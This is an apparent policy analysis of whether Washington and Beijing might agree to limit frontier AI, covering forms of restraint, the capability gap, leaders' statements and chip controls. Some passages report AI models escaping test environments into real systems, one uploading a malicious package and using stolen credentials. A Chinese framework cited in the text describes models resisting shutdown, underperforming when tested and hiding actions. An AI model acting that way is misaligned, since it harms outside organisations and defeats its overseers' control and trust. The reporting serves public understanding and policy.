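# Prospects for United States–China mutual restraint on frontier AI

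## What a mutual limit on frontier AI could cover, and how to judge whether a state means it

The companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are almost all American or Chinese. Since 2023, scientists, company heads and some officials have asked whether the two governments could agree to limit those systems. Under such mutual restraint, each state would accept a limit on condition that the other does too. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed on a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents, but they had not agreed to limit how capable a system either country may build. Whether they will go further depends a good deal on what "limit" means, because people use the word for anything from a phone call to a complete halt.

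Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, was frontier AI then but is far from it now. Developers train such a model by having computers adjust billions of internal numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model performs well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. People who design limits like this measure because operations need chips, and an inspector can count chips. But compute is only a rough guide to ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model, released in January 2025, with about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet R1 scores higher on Epoch's index of general capability, at 139 to GPT-4's 126.

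Most American frontier models are closed, meaning customers send requests to the company's computers and never hold the model itself. Many leading Chinese developers instead release open-weight models, whose parameters they publish. Anyone with the hardware can run and alter such a model, and the developer cannot recall it, so a limit imposed after publication comes too late for that model. The US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warned in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

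### Six forms of restraint

From weakest to strongest, a limit could take these forms.

1. Warning each other of incidents. One government tells the other when an AI system has done serious harm, or nearly has. It gives up some secrecy about its failures and nothing else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that the United States had proposed this to China for incidents that bear on national security, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

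2. Exchanging test methods. Government testers show each other how they find out what a model can do. Allies already go further and test together, as in UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), where British and American testers examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The price is the value of a private test. A method for measuring whether a model can attack a network gives away something about how to attack one, and developers can train a model to pass a test they have seen. Z.ai, the Chinese maker of GLM-5.2, ranked its model's coding between two recent versions of Claude Opus, an American model; on a software test of its own, CAISI found GLM-5.2 well below an older version.

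3. Limiting uses. Both states keep their models and promise not to do certain things with them. Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, suggested to the UN Security Council that countries start with a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Both countries renounced biological weapons by treaty decades ago, so this promise would cost them next to nothing. A promise to keep AI out of cyberattacks would cost both a lot.

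4. Forbidding capabilities. Each state promises that no AI system will have a certain ability or show a certain behaviour, whatever its owner means to do with it. This is a red line. The state gives up the ability for defence as well as attack, which hurts most in computer security, where the same skill finds a flaw for the person fixing it and the person exploiting it. When OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face's staff turned to closed American models for help and the safeguards blocked them. They fought the attack with a Chinese open model instead, as its chief executive told the Security Council in Roytburg's account.

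5. Pacing. Both states slow the growth of capabilities without halting it, for instance by capping how fast training compute may rise. The leader gives up part of the lead it would otherwise have built, and the follower gives up a quick route to parity. They also have to agree on a number.

6. A pause. Both states halt the training of more capable models, for a set time or until they meet some condition. Each gives up all growth in the meantime and runs the risk that the other carries on in secret. An end date makes a pause cheaper. A condition such as proof that people can control stronger models might take many years to meet.

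The ranking is loose. A ban on one ability that both armed forces badly want could cost more than mild pacing.

### How far apart the two countries are

How much a country gives up by pacing or pausing depends on who is ahead and by how much. Testers who measured the American lead in 2026 mostly put it between four and eight months. In the newest government estimate of general ability, CAISI found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, a gap of about six months. In April, CAISI had put another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, eight months behind. NDTV reports that Britain's AI Security Institute puts the leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten for most of 2025. These estimates are consistent with Epoch AI's calculation that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since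 2023, with a range of four to 14.

Tests of Kimi K3 suggest that America still leads China in AI, though they cover only cyber skills. In July, the model beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking of text models while costing 40% less, which led Axios to title an article *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). The British and American testers then tried the model on cyberattacks. On 41 tasks that involve exploiting a flaw in a web browser's code, Kimi K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32, against 28.5 for the best American models.

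More recent reports give mixed evidence on how far Chinese models trail American ones. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, raised the prospect of a lag of up to nine months. A week later, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reported that Kimi K3's successor had reached the level of a closed American model within 93 days, but still trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index. Both reports can be true, since the American model that Moonshot matched need not have been the best one.

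Some sources express the gap between US and Chinese AI as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at around 3%, and The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. Percentages depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 is about one point behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a high-school mathematics contest but 36 points behind on moving software from one programming language to another. Months are the better unit here, though these comparisons cover only released models and companies also keep unreleased ones.

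As tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) point out in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, even an exact estimate of China's lag in months would leave open what happens if the United States slows down. Some of China's progress comes from American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 papers, patents and other documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones, a practice called distillation. If much of China's progress comes from distillation, slower American progress would slow China too, and a six-month American lead would last longer than six months. If most of it is homegrown, a six-month pause by the United States alone would use up roughly the whole lead.

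The gap in computing power is far wider. Since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. Epoch estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Its median estimate for smuggled chips is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as the unit of measurement), or roughly a third of all the computing power in China, but the range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Chinese customers also rent chips in other countries, which American export controls generally permit. Epoch notes that its smuggling estimate does not cover these rented chips. Domestic production will not close the gap soon. Epoch expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

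China remains about half a year behind the United States, with roughly a seventh of the hardware. A cap on training compute would constrain American companies long before Chinese ones, while a freeze on each country's stock of chips would preserve the American hardware advantage.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Forecasts of very powerful AI moved closer in 2026, and over the summer it emerged that several companies' models had entered other people's computers during tests. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It added a fourth in September, in its alignment assessment of the incidents. In each case the testers had told the model to find a hidden piece of data in a fictional network with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had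 left the internet open. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, sees mainly a failure of containment, and proper isolation would have prevented all four cases. Anthropic at first largely agreed, but later changed its view. When its researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the internet was real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A containment failure also cannot explain a separate case that the British institute reported in August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet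 access, and it still took unauthorised actions. In its own four cases, Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide anything. It nonetheless cites them as a reason for "coordinated, verifiable" pacing, and in late September its chief executive and OpenAI's asked the Security Council for shared rules.

### Four questions for any promise

Most of what governments say about AI safety commits them to nothing. The same four questions help to judge statements from Washington and Beijing. The first is whether the speaker can bind the state. A head of government usually can, at least for a while, but a scientist at a track-two dialogue, where scholars and former officials meet without authority to commit anyone, cannot. The second is whether the limited act is specified clearly enough for an outsider to tell whether the state has kept its promise. The third is whether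 the state is giving up something it wants, because giving up something it never wanted reveals very little about its intentions. The fourth is whether the state and its companies train, spend and legislate as they would if they meant the promise.

The best-known call for a pause is a useful test case because enough time has passed to check what followed. On 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to publicly and verifiably pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the entrepreneur Elon Musk.

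None of the signatories could commit a state to the moratorium, and few could commit a lab. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, and no government adopted the moratorium.

The letter specified how long the pause should last but was vague about what it would prohibit. It offered no test for whether a model was "more powerful" than GPT-4, and OpenAI had not published GPT-4's training compute. A limit set at that level of compute would have allowed DeepSeek's R1, which is a much better model than GPT-4. A limit on test scores could be applied only once there was a model to test, and by then much of the training that the signers wanted to stop would already have happened.

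Most signers had no large model to give up. Even OpenAI would have given up less than it might seem, because its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time. The burden would have fallen on Google, which was behind and working on something stronger. A pause that starts just after the leader has finished a model mainly burdens whoever was about to overtake it, and two governments choosing a start date would face the same problem.

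The labs did not pause, although their releases alone might have suggested they had, because no company released a model clearly stronger than GPT-4 during the six months. Google said in May 2023 that its next model, Gemini, was already in training, and in December presented it as better than GPT-4 on most tests. Musk incorporated a new AI company, xAI, in the same month as the letter. By February 2025 xAI had released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates was trained with about 17 times GPT-4's compute. Releasing it broke no promise, since the six months had long passed, but founding a new lab fits poorly with asking existing ones to stop.

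## What Chinese leaders have said and done about limiting AI

No Chinese official with the authority to bind the state has publicly proposed or accepted a cap on AI capabilities, a slowdown or a pause. Chinese leaders have asked since 2023 that AI stay under human control, and a government standards committee now describes in some detail how it could escape that control. Roughly speaking, Beijing wants AI kept under control but also wants as much of it as possible.

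The weight of a Chinese statement on AI depends on who makes it. Xi Jinping, who leads both the party and the state, can make commitments on China's behalf. The premier and vice-premiers usually state positions that have already been settled, and foreign ministry spokespeople repeat them. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, writes non-binding frameworks to guide companies.

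### The official texts of 2023 to 2025

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short list of principles, in Beijing on 18 October 2023. In it, China asked that AI always remain under human control and that testing match the level of risk. China also objected to countries using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain. The United States had tightened its export controls on AI chips the day before. Many of the major Chinese texts since then also pair a call for safety with a complaint about access.

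TC260 wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) to implement the initiative. Among future dangers, the framework lists AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself and tries to seize control from people.

In January 2025 Ding Xuexiang spoke about limiting AI at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Ding is a vice-premier and one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, China's top decision-making body. He said that a driver who does not trust the brakes cannot press the accelerator with confidence. The comparison implies that safeguards would allow AI development to go faster, so it is not a call to slow down.

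Three months later, at a Politburo study session on AI, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks and opportunities. He told officials to build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and to make China self-reliant in AI, including advanced chips.

In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, possibly headquartered in Shanghai, according to CGTN's *Chinese Premier Li Qiang calls on countries to coordinate AI governance* (2025). The government published its Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. The plan's 13 points cover topics including data, energy use, open source, technical standards and help for poorer countries. Its safety proposals call for risk assessments and for countries to share information about threats, but they don't limit what anyone may build.

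In September 2025, TC260 issued version 2.0 of its framework, which made preventing loss of control a governing principle under the heading of trustworthy application. Loss of control had previously been one item in a long list of risks. ChinaTechNews' *China's Strategic Response to AI Escaping Human Control* (2026) describes the 2025 text as a set of principles for stopping AI from "breaking loose". Principles of this kind call for developers to keep control of a system but do not set a level of capability above which it should not be built.

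### Xi takes up "loss of control"

Xi himself used the phrase "loss of control" on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a collection of specialists' comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls this his first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. He had given a similar warning at a Politburo session in January, but about future technologies in general.

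*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026) carries more weight than any other Chinese statement on limiting AI, so it is the best one to test against the four questions for judging a promise. Xi can bind the state, but in this speech he committed it to nothing that an outsider could check. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, the same list as in April 2025, and for constantly refined measures to "forestall loss of control". Those measures deal with systems that already exist or soon will, and none of them would require a company to stop training.

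Xi also offered no concessions. He called AI a new engine of world growth, encouraged open source and compared the technology to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, Beijing's usual phrase for American export controls.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) went further two months later. Its preface warns that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, with each round of progress speeding up the next, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction outrun their ability to foresee and control it. In 2024 the committee had written about rogue AI as a future possibility, but it now describes reported behaviour. Some models refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and rewrote or disabled the shutdown script. Others noticed that they were in a test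 and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Others broke out of their test environment and into real outside systems to get a better score. The committee names no companies, but this last behaviour matches the break-ins that American developers disclosed over the summer.

Two passages in the framework could one day support a real limit. TC260 wants experts to study shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks. It also wants regulators to grade risks by how people use a system, how widely they use it and how intelligent it is, and to match countermeasures to the grade. A rule that applies above a certain level of intelligence would limit capability. But for now the framework's five principles contain no such limit, and the committee introduces them by calling the promotion of AI innovation and development the "first priority". It also lists American-style export controls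 as a safety risk because they can cut off the supply of chips and software.

Xi added little at the two autumn summits. At the White House on 24 September, according to Xinhua's official readout, *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈* (2026), he asked for continued dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and for people to keep control of the technology. He also said the two countries should each play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), on the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, has one sentence on AI, after drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud. In it, Xi said the two governments should coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. But on the same day he urged the other Asia-Pacific leaders to "encourage the broad application of AI" (Xi, 2026, *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping*).

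The clearest limit on AI that Xi has accepted is on how it is used. In November 2024, he and President Biden affirmed that people, not AI, should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, though neither country had planned to hand that decision to AI.

### Beijing's answer to the calls for a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow the rate at which they advance their models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. When a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about the call two days later, its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, did not endorse it. He said that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

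On that same Monday, TC260 released Framework 3.0, with its warning about self-improving AI. When a reporter asked again on Tuesday, Guo sounded closer to TC260's position. He said China took AI's risks seriously and the world should "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control". According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), he added that no single country or enterprise could find effective solutions alone and that the United Nations should be the main channel, but he did not address the remedy.

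This brush-off is weaker evidence against Chinese interest in mutual restraint than it seems, because Amodei had not offered China an even bargain. The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) reported that he warned in the same essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" and asked Washington to keep restricting advanced chip sales. A Chinese official who endorsed the slowdown would have seemed to endorse the chip controls as well. As a company head, Amodei also could not have promised anything on behalf of the American government. Nobody outside the Chinese government knows how it would answer a formal American proposal that came with looser controls.

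Chinese experts have been blunter than the officials. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict AI "because of one concern or another". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal 2026) reports that Gao wanted regulators to make systems trustworthy but not limit progress. Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but few advisers would say this in public if they expected the leadership to announce the opposite soon.

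### What Chinese companies have to do

China regulates AI more tightly than the United States does in some ways, but its rules do not limit how capable a model can be. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service able to influence opinion has had to pass a security assessment and register the model with the authorities before release. The system is still in use. Beijing announced two newly registered services in July 2026, and Shanghai announced two more in September.

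The assessment mostly covers the content of a model's answers. Under the test rules that TC260 published in 2024, a developer draws questions from a bank of at least 2,000 and must show that at least 90% of the answers are acceptable. The rules list 31 risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values" and including discrimination and violations of commercial secrets and personal rights. A model capable of hacking a power grid could in principle pass if its answers to the test questions were acceptable. The 2023 regulation also exempts research and internal use, so a company can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it.

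Registration shows that the Chinese state can make every large developer submit a model before launch. Beijing could add tests for dangerous capabilities to that process. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing in DigiChina, expects more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what companies may publish. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group notes that China for now imposes only modest requirements on the underlying models.

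China also has a body that resembles the British and American testing institutes. Several universities, state research institutes and laboratories launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025, around the time of the Paris AI summit. It represents China at international meetings on AI safety. It is a network and cannot order a company to submit or delay a model.

### Where the money and effort go

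Most of what the Chinese government does about AI is meant to spread its use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *人工智能的四个“时代之问”中国如何作答* (2026), an essay by a law scholar at Tongji University on how China answers Xi's questions about AI, sums up the approach as guarding the floor on safety and lifting the ceiling on innovation. A limit on AI capabilities would conflict with the second of these goals.

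A Chinese state fund for the semiconductor industry also raised 344 billion yuan (around $47 billion) for its third round in 2024. When the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed to comply with export controls, Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected security flaws and discouraged firms from buying the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales fell from $4.6 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to about $50 million in the quarter ending in October.

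China's spending on a whole domestic chip industry suggests that it does not expect to stop its companies training larger models, but does not prove that it would refuse a limit. A state that fears losing its supplier will build its own factories whatever it thinks about AI risk. China has reason for that fear, since American political pressure for tighter chip controls had not eased around the time of Trump's visit in May 2026, according to a commentary from Fudan University. The thin orders also suggest that permission to buy a second-best American chip is a weak inducement for Beijing.

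China's open-weight releases are the part of its conduct least consistent with its talk of controlling AI. TC260 itself lists the fact that their safeguards can be removed as a safety risk. Xi nonetheless encouraged open source in July, weeks after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Schaefer thinks Xi sees a rare opportunity to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while cheap American open models are scarce. Press reports over the summer suggested that Beijing might restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Arcesati points out that it might do so to stop know-how leaking abroad rather than out of concern about how the models behave.

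### Governance is not restraint

When Chinese officials talk about AI governance, they include technical standards, training for developing countries, access to computing power and the right of every state to build AI. Very little of this involves restraint, so a call for more governance is not necessarily a proposal to build less.

The contrast with Washington makes the confusion worse. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) contrasted Trump's opposition to curbs with Xi's remark about human control, which it said showed "some openness to setting boundaries". Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) drew much the same contrast after Shenzhen. Xi does sound more cautious than Trump, but almost any statement about safety looks like an offer when compared with Trump's objection to regulation in general. Xi has not named a boundary.

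"Control" is also ambiguous. The Chinese word for "controllable", *kekong*, has appeared throughout the country's AI policy for years. Arcesati notes that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. A censor who wants chatbots to avoid Tiananmen and a scientist who fears a machine that resists shutdown can both ask for controllable AI. The word for "loss of control", *shikong*, is narrower, which is why Xi's use of it attracted notice.

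Some press reports make Beijing sound more hostile than its officials have been. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) ran under a line saying that Beijing had rejected a pacing plan, and quoted Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, as saying that China is "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. This is Su's view rather than a Chinese official's, though he may well be right.

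### Three explanations for what Beijing says

The first explanation is that Chinese leaders are afraid of losing control of AI. The best evidence is that Xi raised the subject at closed Politburo sessions in April 2025 and January 2026, before he did so in Shanghai. A government trying to impress foreigners would save its warnings for foreign audiences. Lu adds that Xi gave AI safety more than the usual brief mention at a national science conference in July. Safety used to come near the bottom of leaders' speeches, and she sees its greater prominence as a subtle but meaningful shift. TC260's frameworks have become more concrete with each version, though they are not binding. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that publishes reports on AI safety in China, also sees real progress. Its head, Brian Tse, wrote in *Time* in August 2025 that China had already issued more national AI standards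 that year than in the previous three years combined.

But that total counts a standard for labelling synthetic images the same as one for stopping a runaway agent. Arcesati doubts that the leadership worries about misaligned AI the way Western safety researchers do. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech took human control to mean preserving people's judgement and power in an age of AI, a much broader concern than misalignment. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable. Policymakers who hold that view would seek better rules and see no need to stop development.

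Beijing does not appear to be talking about safety to gain time and loosen export controls, although it has an obvious motive to do so. China trails in both models and computing power, it dislikes the controls, and its texts have tied safety to market access since the first day of the 2023 initiative. But an American slowdown would have given China time to catch up, and in September 2026 the heads of three leading American companies had just spoken in favour of one. Guo could easily have encouraged them, but he complained about fear-mongering. The chip controls attached to Amodei's proposal partly explain his reaction, but a government trying to gain time could have welcomed the slowdown and objected to the controls.

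The remaining explanation, that China wants to lead in writing the world's AI rules, fits more of what Beijing has done than any other. The organisation that Li proposed in 2025 was established in Shanghai a year later. It had 29 founding member states, according to 央视网's *面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), a commentary from the state broadcaster. Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, AI centres with six regional groupings and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Vaid (2026), in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation*, sees this diplomacy as a challenge to American dominance. According to Lu, China talks about safety partly because a country that wants others to follow its rules has to show that it shares their worries.

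Ambition of this kind is only a partial explanation. Schaefer says China's earlier attempts to set up technology governance bodies achieved little, and she wants to see a broader range of countries join this one before she calls it a success. A wish to impress countries such as Kenya or Brazil also doesn't explain why Xi warns his own Politburo.

China's international activity on AI probably stems mostly from its wish to lead in setting the rules, while its domestic warnings reflect a real but loosely defined fear of losing control of the technology. Both motives are compatible with modest agreements such as the incident channel, but neither has yet led Beijing to slow AI development. If the fear starts to guide policy, the first signs should appear in domestic regulation, which China can change without American agreement. Regulators could place new burdens on Chinese companies by adding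 tests for hacking or self-copying to the registration process, extending registration to models that companies use only internally, or forbidding developers to publish the weights of models that fail the tests.

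## What American leaders have said and done about limiting AI

No American official with the power to commit the country has proposed capping AI capabilities, slowing their growth or pausing development, and President Donald Trump has repeatedly spoken against regulating AI. But in June 2026 his administration made Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for nearly three weeks. The American position could change, because a new Congress takes office in January 2027 and several of the companies that Trump wants to shield from regulation have started asking for it.

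### Speed before safety in 2025

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, President Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The order set no caps, but it was the closest the federal government had come to a rule based on training compute.

In February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance told an AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and he advised other governments against partnering with authoritarian regimes on AI. The United States then declined to sign the summit's closing declaration, which China signed. The declaration contained no specific commitments, so the refusal was mostly symbolic.

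The Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. *Viewpoint* (2025), a commentary in Insurance Journal, criticised the plan for leaving out superintelligence. Fortune (2025) described three of Trump's officials, David Sacks, Sriram Krishnan and Michael Kratsios, as the main advocates in Washington of fast deployment and minimal regulation. Even so, the plan assigned CAISI to test frontier models for national security risks, and it recommended exploring ways to make advanced chips reveal their location. Location tracking was meant to catch smugglers, but inspectors checking an agreement with China would want a similar capability.

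In September 2025 Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI". That position rules out a UN regulator but not a bargain between two governments, and it conflicts with Beijing's view that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. A day earlier, Trump had told the General Assembly that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the ban on biological weapons, so he does not oppose all verified international limits.

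### What Trump said in the autumn of 2026

In mid-September 2026, as the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slower pace, Trump said that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the danger, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On 14 September he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). On 24 September, with Xi at the White House, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", referring to the rules on AI. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

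By early November Trump had softened. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, in Shenzhen, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". That quotation comes from Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

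The remark about guardrails is the most informative of these because it came with a condition that an agreement could meet. A limit that also bound China need not leave America far behind it. Trump has not drawn that conclusion in public, though, and his statements do poorly on the four questions. He can bind the executive branch while he holds office, but he has never said what a guardrail would forbid, so nobody could tell whether he had kept his word. He also has not named anything he would give up.

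Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has been more specific. In a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations on 10 November, he said a new dialogue with China would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two governments to share good practice on testing advanced models before release, and mentioned the direct channel for reporting serious incidents. *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes him using that phrase to describe the aim of the wider relationship. He also said that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China and that the two countries' interests would not always align.

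For civilian AI, Bessent offered only warnings and test methods, the two weakest forms of restraint. Ten days later he told CNBC that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He may not want to offer more, because an official who thinks of the lead as a defence will see a pause much like disarmament and will want something substantial in return.

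### Holding back models at home

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) agree, writing in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

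The June episode is the best evidence that Washington can stop a frontier model quickly and without a new law. It is weaker evidence that Washington wants to limit capabilities, because a developer that withdraws a model from customers can still train a better one. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so Beijing could not learn much from it about what Washington considers too dangerous.

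Trump has otherwise preferred promises from companies. On 29 September he and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

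The administration has become a little stricter since then. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and in early December the force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with enough access could tell the government what a company is training, which officials would need to know to enforce any domestic limit.

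### Tighter chip rules before a summit

Export controls limit China's AI but not America's, so on their own they are not mutual restraint. However, they are the most obvious thing Washington could trade for it.

Changes to the controls during 2026 were mixed. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, a chip one generation behind its best, to approved Chinese customers, and in January the Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case. On 20 November, Bessent said the H200 was still the most advanced chip that China could buy and credited Trump with a "very firm line". He conceded that Chinese companies had ordered few of them.

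On 16 November, the Trump administration tightened controls on the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The new rule took effect at once and requires overseas data centres that serve companies in China, Russia, Iran and Cuba to identify their end users. It also adds licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, notes that this is an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before it takes comments.

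The department issued the rule on the day Trump left for Asia, three days before he met Xi. A scandal at home explains the timing at least as well as a deliberate show of toughness does. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman. She used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that the Justice Department is investigating over the possible diversion of Nvidia chips to China. Bessent had said publicly that the Commerce Department was late in restricting sales to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood "both sides of it".

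Trump finds it understandable to hold back a chip rule for the sake of good relations, so he may be willing to bargain over chip rules. But the scandal has made concessions riskier for him, and Congress may prevent him from making some of them. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, to extend export controls to remote access. Senators have proposed making the Commerce Department track where chips go and letting Congress review licences for advanced chip sales to China. If Congress could block a licence, Trump would have less to offer Xi.

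### What the new Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. Members of both parties want tighter chip controls, but Republicans have given much less support to limits on American companies. In hearings in early December, the Republican Brian Mast accused Huang of "very willful blindness". The strongest bill on frontier AI had only one Republican sponsor.

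Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline of the bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November, the same day that Trump spoke in Shenzhen against robust regulation. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs said that companies were writing their own rules "while their own models break out of test environments". The bill would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before they are used, even internally. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

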